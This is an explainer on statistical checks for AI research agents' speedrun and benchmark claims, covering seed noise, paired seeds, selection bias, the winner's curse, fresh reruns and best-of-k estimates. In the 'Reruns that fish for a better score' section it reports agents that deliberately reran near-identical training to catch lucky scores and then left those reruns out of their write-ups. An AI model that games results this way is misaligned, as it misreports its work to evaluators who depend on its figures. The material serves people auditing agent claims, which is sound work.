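The one-in-a-thousand figure applies to a false claim of reaching 3.28, not to a false claim of beating the baseline. Suppose the baseline's true average at 3,290 steps is exactly 3.27859. If an agent submitted the baseline unchanged and claimed 3,280 steps, it would pass on eight fresh seeds about 22% of the time and be counted as a ten-step improvement. For a claim of 3,240 steps, the chance is below one in 10,000. Prime Intellect uses the same eight seeds for every claim, so the true chances are probably lower. In the company's results, every model except GLM 5.3, which never set a record, reached 3,240 steps or fewer, so each of those models very likely did beat the baseline. Their order near the bottom is uncertain,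 because three of them finished at 3,230, 3,232 and 3,234 steps, and two steps is far less than the check can resolve.

### Paired seeds

The formulas so far assume that the luck in the submission's runs is independent of the luck in the baseline's. With paired seeds, the evaluator trains both versions on the same seeds and subtracts the scores seed by seed. Whatever a seed does to both versions cancels. If ρ is the correlation between the two versions' scores on the same seed, and both have standard deviation σ,

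standard error with paired seeds = σ√(2(1 − ρ)/m)

A correlation of 0.9 reduces the number of runs needed to a tenth. Here are five invented pairs of speedrun losses:

| Seed | Baseline | Submission | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2812 | 3.2806 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 3.2789 | 3.2781 | 0.0008 |
| 3 | 3.2801 | 3.2798 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 3.2822 | 3.2815 | 0.0007 |
| 5 | 3.2796 | 3.2790 | 0.0006 |

The average gain is 0.0006, or about 17 steps. If we treat the data as ten unrelated runs, the standard error is 0.0008, and the gain is indistinguishable from luck. But the five gains vary very little. Their standard error is 0.00008, so the average gain is about seven standard errors above zero.

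Pairing can work on the speedrun because GPU drift there is much smaller than the variation between seeds. Several models in Prime Intellect's experiment found this and rebuilt their testing around shared seeds. The company says this lets them detect differences that ordinary tests using the same amount of compute would miss.

However, a small difference between reruns of identical code with the same seed shows only that the seed determines most of the luck for that code, not that different code would have the same luck on that seed. Changing the learning rate used late in training probably preserves most of the correlation between the two versions' scores. Changing the shape of the model changes the initial weights that the seed produces, so a seed that is lucky for one version may not be lucky for the other.

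Pairing hardly helped in Zanolini and Le's forty repeated runs, which used the same ten seeds for all four recipes. The confidence interval for the gain from halving the batch implies a standard error of 12.8 millibits when the analysis respects the pairs. Ignoring the pairs and using only each recipe's own spread gives 11.6. For halving the depth, the standard error is 13.7 with pairing and 14.6 without. Those edits changed a great deal, including how many steps each run completed, so the result is weak evidence about the finer adjustments that speedrun agents make. An evaluator can measure how much seed noise cancelled directly from the spread of the paired differences.

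Several seeds are still necessary. A comparison on one shared seed can measure the edit's effect precisely for that seed, but the edit may help on that seed and hurt on others.

### Unequal noise and odd distributions

When the submission is noisier than the baseline, the standard error of the difference is √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/m), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two versions' standard deviations and m is the number of runs of each. An evaluator who measures only the baseline's noise will underestimate this standard error. On the Mac mini the baseline's standard deviation was 11.1 millibits, so with three runs of each version the evaluator would set a margin of 21 millibits for 1% false acceptance. If a useless edit raises the submission's standard deviation to 34.8 millibits, as halving the batch did, the true standard error is 21 millibits and the check accepts the edit 16% of the time. If the standard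 deviation rises to 111.9 millibits, as it did with both halvings, the check accepts the edit 37% of the time.

Noise helps a submission whose true gain is smaller than the margin and hurts one whose true gain is well above it. Zanolini and Le calculate the effect on a contest that pays for measured gains. Doubling the noise in a submission's runs would raise its expected payout by 42% if its true gain were 20 millibits and lower it by 9% if its true gain were 60. An entrant with a weak idea therefore has a reason to make their code's results noisier. The remedy is to estimate each version's spread from its own runs, as Welch's t-test does, and to give the noisier version more of the runs.

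The assumption that errors follow a normal curve matters less, at least for lenient checks. Zanolini and Le repeated their simulation with errors drawn from their actual runs, which do not follow a normal curve. The acceptance rates for a null change were 16.3% and 15.7%, against 15.9% in theory. A one-in-a-thousand rule is harder to verify because it depends on the extreme tail, and 26 or 40 measured runs provide almost no information about events that rare.

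Scores that fall into two groups can mislead even a lenient check. On the hardest task, each run of the web-browsing model that Sahu and Pandey fine-tuned had about a 30% chance of landing in the failing group. If a change has no effect, and both the changed version and the original are trained three times, there is a 23% chance that all three new runs succeed while at least one of the old ones fails. A permutation test doesn't assume that scores follow a particular distribution. It lists every way of dividing the scores into two groups of the same sizes and counts how many divisions give a gap at least as large as the real one. With three runs a side there are only 20 divisions, so the p-value can't be lower than 1 in 20. With five runs a side there are 252.

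### Aster's 1.6 seconds

Published records often have smaller gains than these examples. *Aster* (Bicker, 2026) describes an AI agent that cut the speedrun's clock-time record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight iterations, a gain of about 1.6%. That is still above the median improvement in the competition's history, which Zanolini and Le put at 1.2%.

Bicker doesn't report how many timing runs support the 1.6-second saving or how much their times varied. How much this matters depends on how steady the machine was. If run times for the same code had a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, one run of each version would be enough, because a change with no effect would appear to save at least 1.6 seconds only about once in 12,000 comparisons. If the standard deviation were 1 second, that would happen in 13% of comparisons, and getting the rate below 1% would take five runs of each version.

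Bicker takes the 96.8 seconds from the competition's records, and a fair comparison needs both programs timed on the same machine under the same rules. In Jordan's record table, the time for one record rose from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes when the timing rules changed in early 2025, even though the code was the same. That 2.2% increase is larger than Aster's gain.

There is still good reason to believe the gain. Aster rewrote GPU routines to load memory more efficiently and skip unnecessary recomputation. Such edits have an obvious mechanism for saving time, and an engineer can time a single routine thousands of times in isolation. They also leave the mathematics of training nearly unchanged, so the loss should hardly move. The rules in *record submissions*, for a similar contest scored on prediction error, follow this reasoning. They require enough runs to show an improvement at p < 0.01 (luck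 alone would produce a gain that large less than 1% of the time), but waive this requirement for edits that only make the code faster. In a contest scored on time, the same waiver would exempt the speedup itself, which is the result that needs checking.

The speedrun requires an average validation loss of at most 3.28 because runs vary, but Zanolini and Le point out that entrants decide how many runs to make and which logs to post. *Record* (2026), an entry in another short-training contest, reports its results better in a single line, giving an average of 1.08563 bits per byte over five seeds with a standard deviation of 0.0007. Readers can calculate from this that the standard error is 0.0003. It also tabulates the score for each seed.

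Later entrants have overtaken Aster. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) reports a time of 81.2 seconds in May 2026. Its developers gained 0.6 seconds by changing the attention layers, which let them cut 30 training steps. The loss has to be checked as well as the time, because fewer steps would normally leave the model short of the target. A gain this small is also harder to verify. If run times have a standard deviation of 1 second, detecting a 1.6-second gain with 80% probability and a 1% false acceptance rate takes 8 runs of each version, while detecting a 0.6-second gain takes 56. But 112 runs of 81 seconds take only two and a half hours of training in total.

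### Screening on one seed, confirming on eight

Elsewhere, the time needed for eight runs is a serious objection. A training run on the optimizer track takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*. (The average of 1.4 GPU-hours given earlier implies about ten minutes on eight GPUs, but it includes runs that agents stopped early.) Eight runs in a row take at least two hours, so an agent that ran every idea eight times could test nine to twelve ideas a day, compared with 72 to 96 if it ran each idea once. Most ideas fail, and spending eight runs on each failure looks wasteful.

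Zanolini and Le ran into the same problem with five-minute runs. They searched 192 designs for one that kept payments to useless changes below 5%, accepted 80% of candidates with a true gain of 60 millibits, and took less than one machine-hour per candidate. At σ = 37.9 millibits, no design met all three conditions. The smallest design that met the first two used 24 runs, or two machine-hours. Four verifiers each train both versions three times, and at least three of them must find a gain of 30.9 millibits or more. This design would accept about 1.4% of null changes and 86% of the 60-millibit gains. Averaging all 24 runs and making one decision would catch 95% of those gains at the same false-acceptance rate, because a vote discards how far each verifier's result was from the threshold.

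The usual answer to the objection is to screen ideas with one run each and repeat only the promising ones. Suppose an agent has 100 ideas, of which ten improve the score by 60 millibits and the rest have no effect. The noise is 37.9 millibits, and the baseline's average is already well known. Testing every idea eight times at 1% false acceptance takes 800 runs and finds nearly all ten real gains. If the agent instead trains each idea once and gives the eight-run test only to those that appear to gain at least 37.9 millibits, about 14 null changes and 7 real gains pass the screen. This takes about 270 runs in total. The eight-run test then accepts the 7 real gains, with about a 13% chance of also accepting at least one null change. With 800 runs, the agent could screen nearly 300 such ideas and find about 21 real gains, twice as many as by testing every idea eight times.

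The confirming runs must be new, because the screening run helped to choose the idea. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which applies an autoresearch agent to aerospace control problems, follows this rule. The agent searches freely, and once it stops, a separate audit measures the problem's seed noise, retrains the best configuration on fresh seeds, and confirms it only if the gain exceeds the noise by a fixed margin. The audit also tests the configuration's edits individually and removes those that contribute nothing.

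Screening discards the three real gains that had an unlucky first run. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the weaker models made this problem worse by abandoning whole families of ideas after one seed. The stronger models ran borderline ideas on three seeds, used eight only when their own estimate of the noise justified it, and retried failed ideas after the rest of the code had changed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, for instance, set a new record by returning to an optimizer setting it had already tried to tune.

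## Correcting for an agent that keeps its best result

An agent rarely submits the first variant it trains. It may train hundreds in one attempt, and it submits the one that scored best. Prime Intellect prompts its speedrun agents to work this way, telling them never to stop and to "keep beating the current best". The error rates given so far apply to a single comparison that the evaluator planned in advance, but an agent working under this prompt makes hundreds of comparisons and keeps the favorable ones.

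### The best of N equally good variants

Suppose an agent trains N variants once each, and all of them have the same true score as the baseline. Each measured score is off by a random error with standard deviation σ. These errors roughly cancel in the average of the N scores, but the agent keeps only the highest score, which usually overstates the true one.

With two variants, the higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the distance between them. The difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 1.41σ, and a normal variable lies on average 0.80 standard deviations from its mean, so the distance averages 1.13σ. The higher score is therefore 0.56σ too high on average.

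For larger N, the chance that all N errors lie below x standard deviations is Φ(x)^N. The slope of that function is the probability density of the highest error, and averaging over it gives

expected highest error = σ × ∫ x · N · Φ(x)^(N−1) · φ(x) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at x. A computer evaluates the integral easily. The last column of the table converts the result into speedrun steps, at the earlier estimate of 37 steps per standard deviation for a single run.

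| Variants tried | Expected error of the best | Apparent saving in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 21 |
| 4 | 1.03σ | 38 |
| 16 | 1.77σ | 65 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 93 |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 120 |

The error grows slowly with the number of experiments, N, so limiting N does little to reduce it. Averaging four runs of each variant halves the error.

The standard autoresearch loop compares each edit with the best score so far. If none of the edits has any effect, the first has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the baseline's score, the second a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. Over a night of 100 edits, these chances add up to an average of 4.2 apparent improvements, close together at first and then further apart, as in real progress on a hard problem. With the noise of 16.3 millibits per byte that Zanolini and Le measured for their baseline and its renamed copy, the total apparent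 gain would average 41 millibits per byte.

### A hundred tries at a strict check

A strict check with many tries has a similar weakness. If code with no real claim to pass has a 0.1% chance of passing once, its chance of passing at least once in 100 independent tries is

1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%

Bakouch explains the speedrun's statistical threshold as a guard against records that come only from optimizing the seed. It works for a single submission, but if each try has a 0.1% chance of passing by luck, an agent that makes 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of passing at least once. Keeping the total risk at 0.1% over 100 tries requires an error rate of 1 in 100,000 per try, which raises the margin from 3.09 standard errors to 4.26. The evaluator could also keep the margin of 0.00141 and average 16 runs instead of eight. Both corrections require a cap on the number of tries, set beforehand.

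The 9.5% figure assumes that the seed noise is independent on every try. Prime Intellect's August check uses the same eight seeds each time, so an agent that resubmits identical code gets almost the same average again, and a hundred tries give it little more chance of passing than one. Different versions of the code share only part of their noise. The agent can select only on the part that differs, which has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation from the paired-seeds formula. For 100 versions whose true average loss is exactly 3.28, the chance that at least one passes is as follows.

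| Correlation between versions | Chance of at least one false pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 0.1% |

Fixed seeds have their own drawback, because any bias from the choice of seeds never averages out across submissions. If the eight seeds happen to favor this kind of code by one standard error, every claim looks about 13 steps better than it should, and resubmitting will not reveal the bias. An agent can also get different random results without changing the seeds. If its script draws one extra random number before setting the initial weights, every seed produces different weights, which has the same effect as using new seeds.

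### The winner's curse

The winner's curse is the tendency of a result chosen for its high measured score to overstate its true score. If the variants are all equally good, the winner's whole apparent gain is luck. When they differ in quality, the winner is usually both better than average and lucky, and how much of its apparent gain is luck depends on the noise.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate those proportions with a formula from animal breeding. A farmer who breeds from the heaviest animals gets offspring that are heavier than average but lighter than their parents, since some of the parents' weight was due to good luck and not to their genes. Let s be the standard deviation of the variants' true gains, e the standard deviation of the measurement errors, and κ the factor from the first table (1.77 for 16 variants). The winner's measured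 lead over the average variant is κ√(s² + e²). On average, only a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real, so

expected overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

Suppose an agent tries 16 edits whose true gains have a standard deviation of 20 millibits, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 38 millibits per run. If the agent trains each edit once, the winner appears to beat the average edit by 76 millibits, but its true lead is only 16. Training each edit eight times makes the report more accurate and helps the agent pick a better edit, so the apparent lead falls to 43 millibits while the true lead rises to 29. If the agent instead used those 128 runs to try 128 different edits, it would report a lead of 111 millibits, but the true lead would be 24.

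An acceptance margin produces the same bias with only one candidate, if readers hear about the gain only when it passes. Suppose the true gain is μ and the measured gain has a standard error of e. Then, among accepted results,

expected overstatement = e × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (margin − μ) / e

The three-run check from the previous section has a standard error and a margin of 30.9 millibits each, which gives these averages:

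| True gain | Chance of acceptance | Average reported gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 47 | 47 |
| 20 | 36% | 52 | 32 |
| 60 | 83% | 70 | 10 |
| 150 | almost 100% | 150 | 0 |

It is hard to tell from the reports whether an edit does nothing or truly gains 20 millibits. A harmful edit can also look like an improvement. If an edit worsens the score by one standard error and the loop keeps only edits with a measured gain above zero, the measured gain in the kept cases overstates the true effect by 1.53 standard errors on average. The loss then appears as a gain of about half a standard error.

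Raising the margin lets fewer useless edits through but exaggerates the measured gain of those that pass. If the margin is set so that one in a thousand useless edits passes, those that pass appear to improve the score by 3.4 standard errors on average, though their true gain is zero.

### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang measure the curse directly, using loops that edit written instructions rather than training a model. A small language model from Alibaba's Qwen family answers questions under an instruction, which starts as a single sentence such as "Classify the question." A model, usually the same one, then sees four mistakes and writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores each version on a fixed set of test items and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction, a rule Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance. It repeats this for 20 generations.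 The tasks are sorting questions into 50 types, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types, and school mathematics.

The noise comes from having few test items. The variances in the paper imply that a comparison between two instructions has a standard error of 4 to 11 points with 16 items and 1 to 3 points with 256. To find out how good an instruction really is, Hu and Tang also score it on 600 items that the loop never uses.

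They wrote down their main predictions before starting the main runs. These runs covered four combinations of model and task, with eight repeats of each configuration. With 16 selection items, the greedy loops' final reported score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On the bank messages, the loops with 16 items raised their own score by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is within the error.

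The formula is fairly accurate on average for first-generation acceptances, where no earlier choice has used the items. With 16 items, those acceptances overstated the gain by an average of 9.1 points, and the formula predicted 9.0. It was less accurate in some individual settings. In one, the overstatement was 12.9 points and the formula predicted 7.0. In another, the overstatement was 1.9 points and the formula predicted 5.9.

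The curse is worse when the starting point is already good, because few of the proposals are real improvements. Hu and Tang restarted a newer Qwen model from a competent instruction and also tested GEPA, an existing program that evolves instructions. With 16 items, the reported and real gains were:

| Search | Task | Reported gain (points) | Held-out gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop from a competent instruction | Question types | 12.5 | −2.2 |
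| Loop from a competent instruction | Bank messages | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| GEPA from one sentence | Question types | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA from one sentence | Bank messages | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA from a strong program | Question types | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA from a strong program | Bank messages | 25.0 | 4.1 |

The speedrun is a competent starting point in this sense, because people had spent a long time improving the code before any agent worked on it.

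### Stricter rules did not improve the search

Hu and Tang tried three stricter acceptance rules, and none beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. The first required a significant result at the 5% level. The second picked the best instruction on half of the items and kept it only if it also won on the other half. The third used a threshold based on how good proposals had been in a pilot run. With 16 items, the second rule ended 1.6 points below greedy on held-out accuracy and the third 2.1 points below, with standard errors of about 1.2 and 1.1. On question types, the significance test ended 7.4 points below greedy for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger.

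The significance test fails partly because there are only 16 items. To pass at the 5% level, a new instruction must get at least five items right that the old one got wrong, and none wrong that the old one got right. Most useful edits produce a smaller gain than this 31-point lead.

Greedy acceptance is less risky than it looks when items are reused, because an instruction that won by luck keeps its inflated score on those items and later candidates must beat it. Hu and Tang call this effect lock-in. It is consistent with their finding that later acceptances overstated their gains by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 the formula predicts for new items, though they did not isolate the cause. Lock-in can also block real improvements.

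The same thing can happen in autoresearch. After a night of 100 useless edits on the Mac mini, the best stored score would be about 41 millibits better than the code's true mean score. A new edit with a true gain of 20 millibits would beat that stored score in a single run about 10% of the time, compared with 89% if the stored score were accurate. Occasionally rerunning the current best version and replacing its stored score with the average removes most of this problem.

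More accurate measurement did help in some cases. Going from 16 to 256 items raised the real gain on question types by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger, but required sixteen times as much evaluation. The additional items did not detectably help on mathematics. GEPA's real gains did not grow with the number of items either, probably because the small set let it try about ten times as many programs within the same budget.

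How far this carries over to training scripts is uncertain. The arithmetic of selection is the same, and reused items resemble fixed seeds and fixed evaluation text. But nobody has measured what share of an agent's edits to a training script are harmful, and that share affects both the size of the overstatement and which rule is best. The safest lesson is that the rule for choosing what to build on can be lenient as long as the reported number comes from a separate measurement.

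### Selection in searches that train models

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, ran a search that tested ideas by training models. In each of ten rounds, a language model proposed 50 or 80 ideas, and software turned them into code and ran the training. Later rounds built on the ideas that had beaten the baseline. One task was a version of the speedrun with 25 minutes of training. The other was to improve GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, for teaching mathematics to a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

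On the speedrun task, the best of 800 ideas lowered the loss from 3.255 to 3.141. If 800 variants were equally good, seed noise would make the best one look better than it is by about 3.2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss across seeds. Luck alone would explain the gain only if σ were 0.036, nearly thirty times the noise on Prime Intellect's speedrun, so the gain is real. Si and colleagues also retrained the winner on the original speedrun's hardware, where it reached the target loss in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the baseline.

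The mathematics result is less secure. The best of 500 ideas scored 69.4%, against 48.0% for the baseline. If single runs varied by 4.4 points, as in the Greek fine-tuning study, the best of 500 equal variants would appear to gain 13 points, well over half of the 21.4-point improvement. Selection also happens within each run, because the score is the highest accuracy at any point during training. Si and colleagues also compare their best result with the best student solution from a Stanford course, which scored 68.8%. Both were picked from large groups, so the 0.6-point lead is no evidence that the AI's method is better.

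At least on the speedrun task, some of the improvements the search found were real. GPT-5 did better there when it built on earlier results than when it proposed the same number of unrelated ideas. If those earlier results had only been lucky, building on them would not have helped.

### Reruns that fish for a better score

In all these cases the selection is a by-product of the search, but the research group Epoch AI found agents that deliberately sought lucky results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch's InnovationEval test, in which an agent must invent a technique for the later stages of a language model's training and beat a strong baseline. Epoch compared the result with a recent human-written method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol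 each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Neither had seen the SDPO paper.

After struggling, both models repeatedly trained near-identical versions of their method so that chance variation would raise their best score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the metrics, and Sol's write-up did not mention its own reruns.

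Epoch excluded the gains that came from reruns. Without them, Fable 5's method did not improve on the baseline. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. At similar training times, the legitimate part of Sol's method achieved 15%. The drop from 35% to 15% includes the correction for slow training, so it does not measure how much the reruns added.

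In the first table, the best of ten runs scores about 1.5σ above the method's true mean, and choosing the best checkpoint within each run raises the score further. If σ is 2 points, a method that does nothing can appear to gain 3 points or more.

### Fresh reruns

A fresh rerun scores the chosen code again after selection and is used only for reporting. Its error is independent of the selection, so it averages zero. This holds however many variants the agent tried, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the number.

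The agent first commits to one final version. The evaluator then picks seeds that the agent has never used, trains both the submission and the baseline with them, and scores both on data not used in the search. It retrains the baseline because the old score may have been unlucky. The evaluator reports the new difference, even if the gain shrinks or disappears. Choosing the better of the old and new figures would bring the bias back.

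On the speedrun, eight fresh runs of each version take about 22 GPU-hours, compared with the 192 that an agent uses in a day. In Hu and Tang's version of the correction, scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 items uses to score its candidates. This rescoring removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

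An error of 5.7 points is still as large as a typical gain in those experiments. Fresh reruns remove the bias but not the noise, and Hu and Tang estimate that confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items. They also corrected the reported gains with a formula, without new data. This removed most of the bias on average but left errors between −8.5 and +5.8 points in individual settings, because the formula cannot account for luck that all the candidates share.

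A rerun also stops being an independent check once its result is used to make a choice. If the agent sees the result, changes the code and asks for another rerun, the reruns have become part of the search. The same happens when an organiser ranks entries by their reruns. Zanolini and Le describe a contest for faster GPU code that reruns the top 25 entries at least three times on held-out data, which is much better than trusting the original scores. But if all 25 were equally good, the one with the highest three-run average would still score about 1.1σ too high. The winner needs one more set of runs for an accurate score.

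New seeds alone do not help if the agent has tuned its code to the evaluation text. The speedrun's goal allows such tuning, but a claim about web text in general needs to be tested on other documents. Checking that the documents have different labels is not enough, because differently labeled documents can contain the same text. Hu and Tang separated their items by label and later found 12 questions whose exact wording appeared in both the held-out set and the remaining items. Removing the 12 did not change their main conclusions.

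Rerunning the code also doesn't correct for the agent's luck in finding it, and publishing only the best of several attempts adds further selection.

### Telling search from fishing in the logs

An agent can legitimately try 500 ideas and keep the best, provided the reported score comes from fresh reruns of that idea. The agent is being careless if it instead reports the winning run's score as if it were an ordinary measurement. It is deliberately fishing if it adds runs only for another chance at a lucky score, then presents the luck as an improvement.

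A reviewer can start by comparing the code from one run to the next. In a real search, most runs change something that could plausibly affect the score, so a long series of runs that differ only in the seed, or in an edit that does nothing, needs an explanation. Zanolini and Le discuss an example from ECDSA.Fail, a circuit design contest. The test inputs depend on the submitted file, which contains a number that entrants can change without affecting the circuit. Of 400 accepted entries, 19 had changed only that number to get luckier inputs. The remedy in this case is to draw the inputs after submission.

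A careful agent also reruns identical code to measure noise, so repeated runs are not suspicious in themselves. Suppose a log contains six runs of one script, with losses of 3.2805, 3.2811, 3.2798, 3.2792, 3.2803 and 3.2784. An agent that reports the average of 3.2799 with a standard error of 0.0004 has measured its code properly, while one that reports 3.2784 has selected its luckiest run. It also matters whether the agent fixed the number of runs beforehand or stopped as soon as one came out well.

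Deciding whether the selection was careless or deliberate requires evidence of what the agent knew. The InnovationEval transcripts contained unusually direct evidence, but Owen and Bye still leave open to what extent the behaviour was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. The correction to the score is the same in each case, but the motive affects how much of the agent's other work needs checking.

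These corrections depend on a complete log of runs. Entrants to ECDSA.Fail search for lucky numbers on their own computers, so the public record contains only the successes. An agent's own notes can be incomplete in the same way, as Sol's write-up was. A log kept by the system that runs the jobs is safer. In the set-up Bakouch describes, agents submit their training runs to a shared queue, and the queue's records can list every run whether or not the agent mentions it.

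## Summarising several attempts by mean, median or best-of-k

Fresh reruns measure how good one submission is, but the same agent would probably submit something different on its next attempt. To describe the agent, an evaluator needs several attempts and a way to combine their scores into one number. Suppose five attempts at the speedrun save 10, 12, 15, 20 and 48 training steps, and assume for now that each figure comes from enough reruns to be accurate.

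The mean saving is 21 steps. It estimates the average saving per attempt over many attempts, which matters to someone who will use every result. The median, the middle score, is 15. About half of all attempts should do better than the median and half worse, so it suits someone who will run the agent only once and wants to know what to expect. One attempt, which saved 48 steps, pulls the mean above the other four scores. If it had saved 480, the mean would be 107 and the median would still be 15.

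Best-of-k is the right summary for someone who will run the agent k times and keep only the best result. It can mean either the highest score observed in k attempts or the expected value of that highest score. The expected value describes the agent better, because the observed maximum depends on how lucky those k attempts were.

Failed attempts belong in all of these summaries. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 24.3% over three runs of a 14-billion-parameter model on CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition dataset. Only one run produced a valid solution. If the other two counted as zero, as the reported standard deviation implies, the valid run scored 72.9%, the median is 0%, and no run scored near the mean. After further training of the model, the mean rose to 66.7% with two valid runs, so both must have scored 100%. That is suspicious, since even excellent image models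 mislabel a few of these pictures, but it is easy to miss when only the mean is given. On the speedrun, a failed attempt should count as zero steps saved, because the user still has the baseline.

### Estimating best-of-k from n attempts

Five attempts give only one observed best-of-5, but they contain ten different groups of three. Averaging the highest score in each group estimates best-of-3. The score of 48 is the highest in six of the groups, 20 in three and 15 in one:

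(6 × 48 + 3 × 20 + 1 × 15) / 10 = 36.3

The general formula avoids listing the groups. Sort the n scores from worst to best and call the i-th one xᵢ. That score is the best of its group whenever the other k − 1 members come from the i − 1 scores below it, which happens in C(i−1, k−1) of the C(n, k) groups. (C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.) So

expected best-of-k = sum over i from k to n of xᵢ × C(i−1, k−1) / C(n, k)

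| k | Estimated best-of-k (steps saved) | Weight on the score of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0 | 20% |
| 2 | 29.4 | 40% |
| 3 | 36.3 | 60% |
| 4 | 42.4 | 80% |
| 5 | 48.0 | 100% |

Best-of-1 is the mean. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) proves that the formula is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repeats of the whole set of attempts.

An older formula from *Show Your Work* (2019) draws the k scores with replacement, so the same attempt can appear twice in a group. That makes the groups less varied and the estimates too low. For the five scores above it gives 32.4 for best-of-3 and 38.4 for best-of-5. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this formula is biased and derived the unbiased version.

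### Pass-or-fail tasks

On a task with only two outcomes, a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. The best of k attempts then scores 1 if any of them passes, and its expected value is the probability of at least one pass, known as pass@k. With c passes in n attempts, the formula reduces to

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose an attempt at the speedrun passes if it saves at least 18 steps. Two of the five attempts pass, so pass@1 is 40%. Only one of the ten possible groups of three attempts contains no pass, so pass@3 is 90%. Converting scores to pass or fail loses information, because an attempt that saves 20 steps counts the same as one that saves 48.

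A stricter measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts pass. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran several agents ten times on each of 500 software-repair tasks. One agent had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If its chance of passing had been 34.4% on every task, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The real figures are closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. The evaluator therefore has to calculate pass@k for each task before averaging.

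If all five attempts fail, the formula gives an estimate of zero for every k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that this does not establish that the true probability is zero. An agent with a 45% chance of passing each attempt would fail all five about one time in twenty.

### Why the best score rises with the number of attempts

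With more attempts, the best observed result can only rise or stay the same, even if the agent isn't improving. If savings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 steps, the best of two attempts is on average 17 steps above the mean, and the best of eight is 43 above it. A team that makes eight attempts would therefore report saving 26 more steps, on average, than a team that makes two with the same agent.

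Researchers who train neural networks by hand have had this problem for years. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) notes that papers usually leave out the number of experiments behind their best model, so results from different teams are not comparable. *Show Your Work* proposes reporting the expected maximum for every number of trials up to the number run. The same method works for agents. If one agent has twenty attempts and another has five, the evaluator can compare their estimated best-of-5 scores.

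Even when two agents are compared at the same k, which one wins can depend on the k chosen. Walder and Karkhanis trained copies of a small Google model, Gemma 2, to solve mathematics problems, rewarding one for single answers and another for the best of eight. The first solved 22.2% of problems with one try and 42.6% with sixteen, while the second solved 20.7% and 48.4%. Milletarì and Kundu found that an advantage at k = 1 can also disappear as k grows. Reinforcement learning clearly improved a Qwen model's pass@1 on business tasks, but the difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5, and the two versions were almost indistinguishable at pass@20.

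Agents with the same best score can differ in their other runs. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, Claude Opus and Qwen both had a best score of 0.80, but one of Qwen's three runs scored only 0.10.

### Real variety and luck in a best score

The discussion so far has assumed that each score is accurate. In practice an evaluator often scores each submission once, so the best of several attempts is subject to the winner's curse, just like the best variant in a search. Suppose the true quality of the agent's submissions varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 30 steps (the attempt variation), and the scoring noise has a standard deviation of 40 steps, close to the earlier estimates for a single speedrun run. The agent makes four attempts, and the evaluator reports the best score.

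The earlier formula applies, with κ equal to 1.0294 for four attempts:

standard deviation of measured scores = √(30² + 40²) = 50

reported lead over the average attempt = 1.0294 × 50 = 51.47

share of that lead that is real = 30² / 50² = 0.36

true lead = 0.36 × 51.47 = 18.53

The reported best of the four submissions is about 51 steps above the agent's mean, but the chosen submission's true score is only about 19 steps above it, and the other 33 steps are luck. The submission with the best true score is on average 31 steps above the mean, but because of noise, choosing by a single scoring run often picks a different one. Even with only two attempts, this method picks the worse submission 30% of the time.

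More scoring runs help more here than more attempts do:

| Plan | Reported lead (steps) | True lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Four attempts, one scoring run each | 51 | 19 |
| Eight attempts, one scoring run each | 71 | 26 |
| Four attempts, eight scoring runs each | 34 | 28 |

The 28 extra scoring runs in the last plan take about 39 GPU-hours in total, at 1.4 GPU-hours per run, while four more day-long attempts on eight GPUs take 768 GPU-hours.

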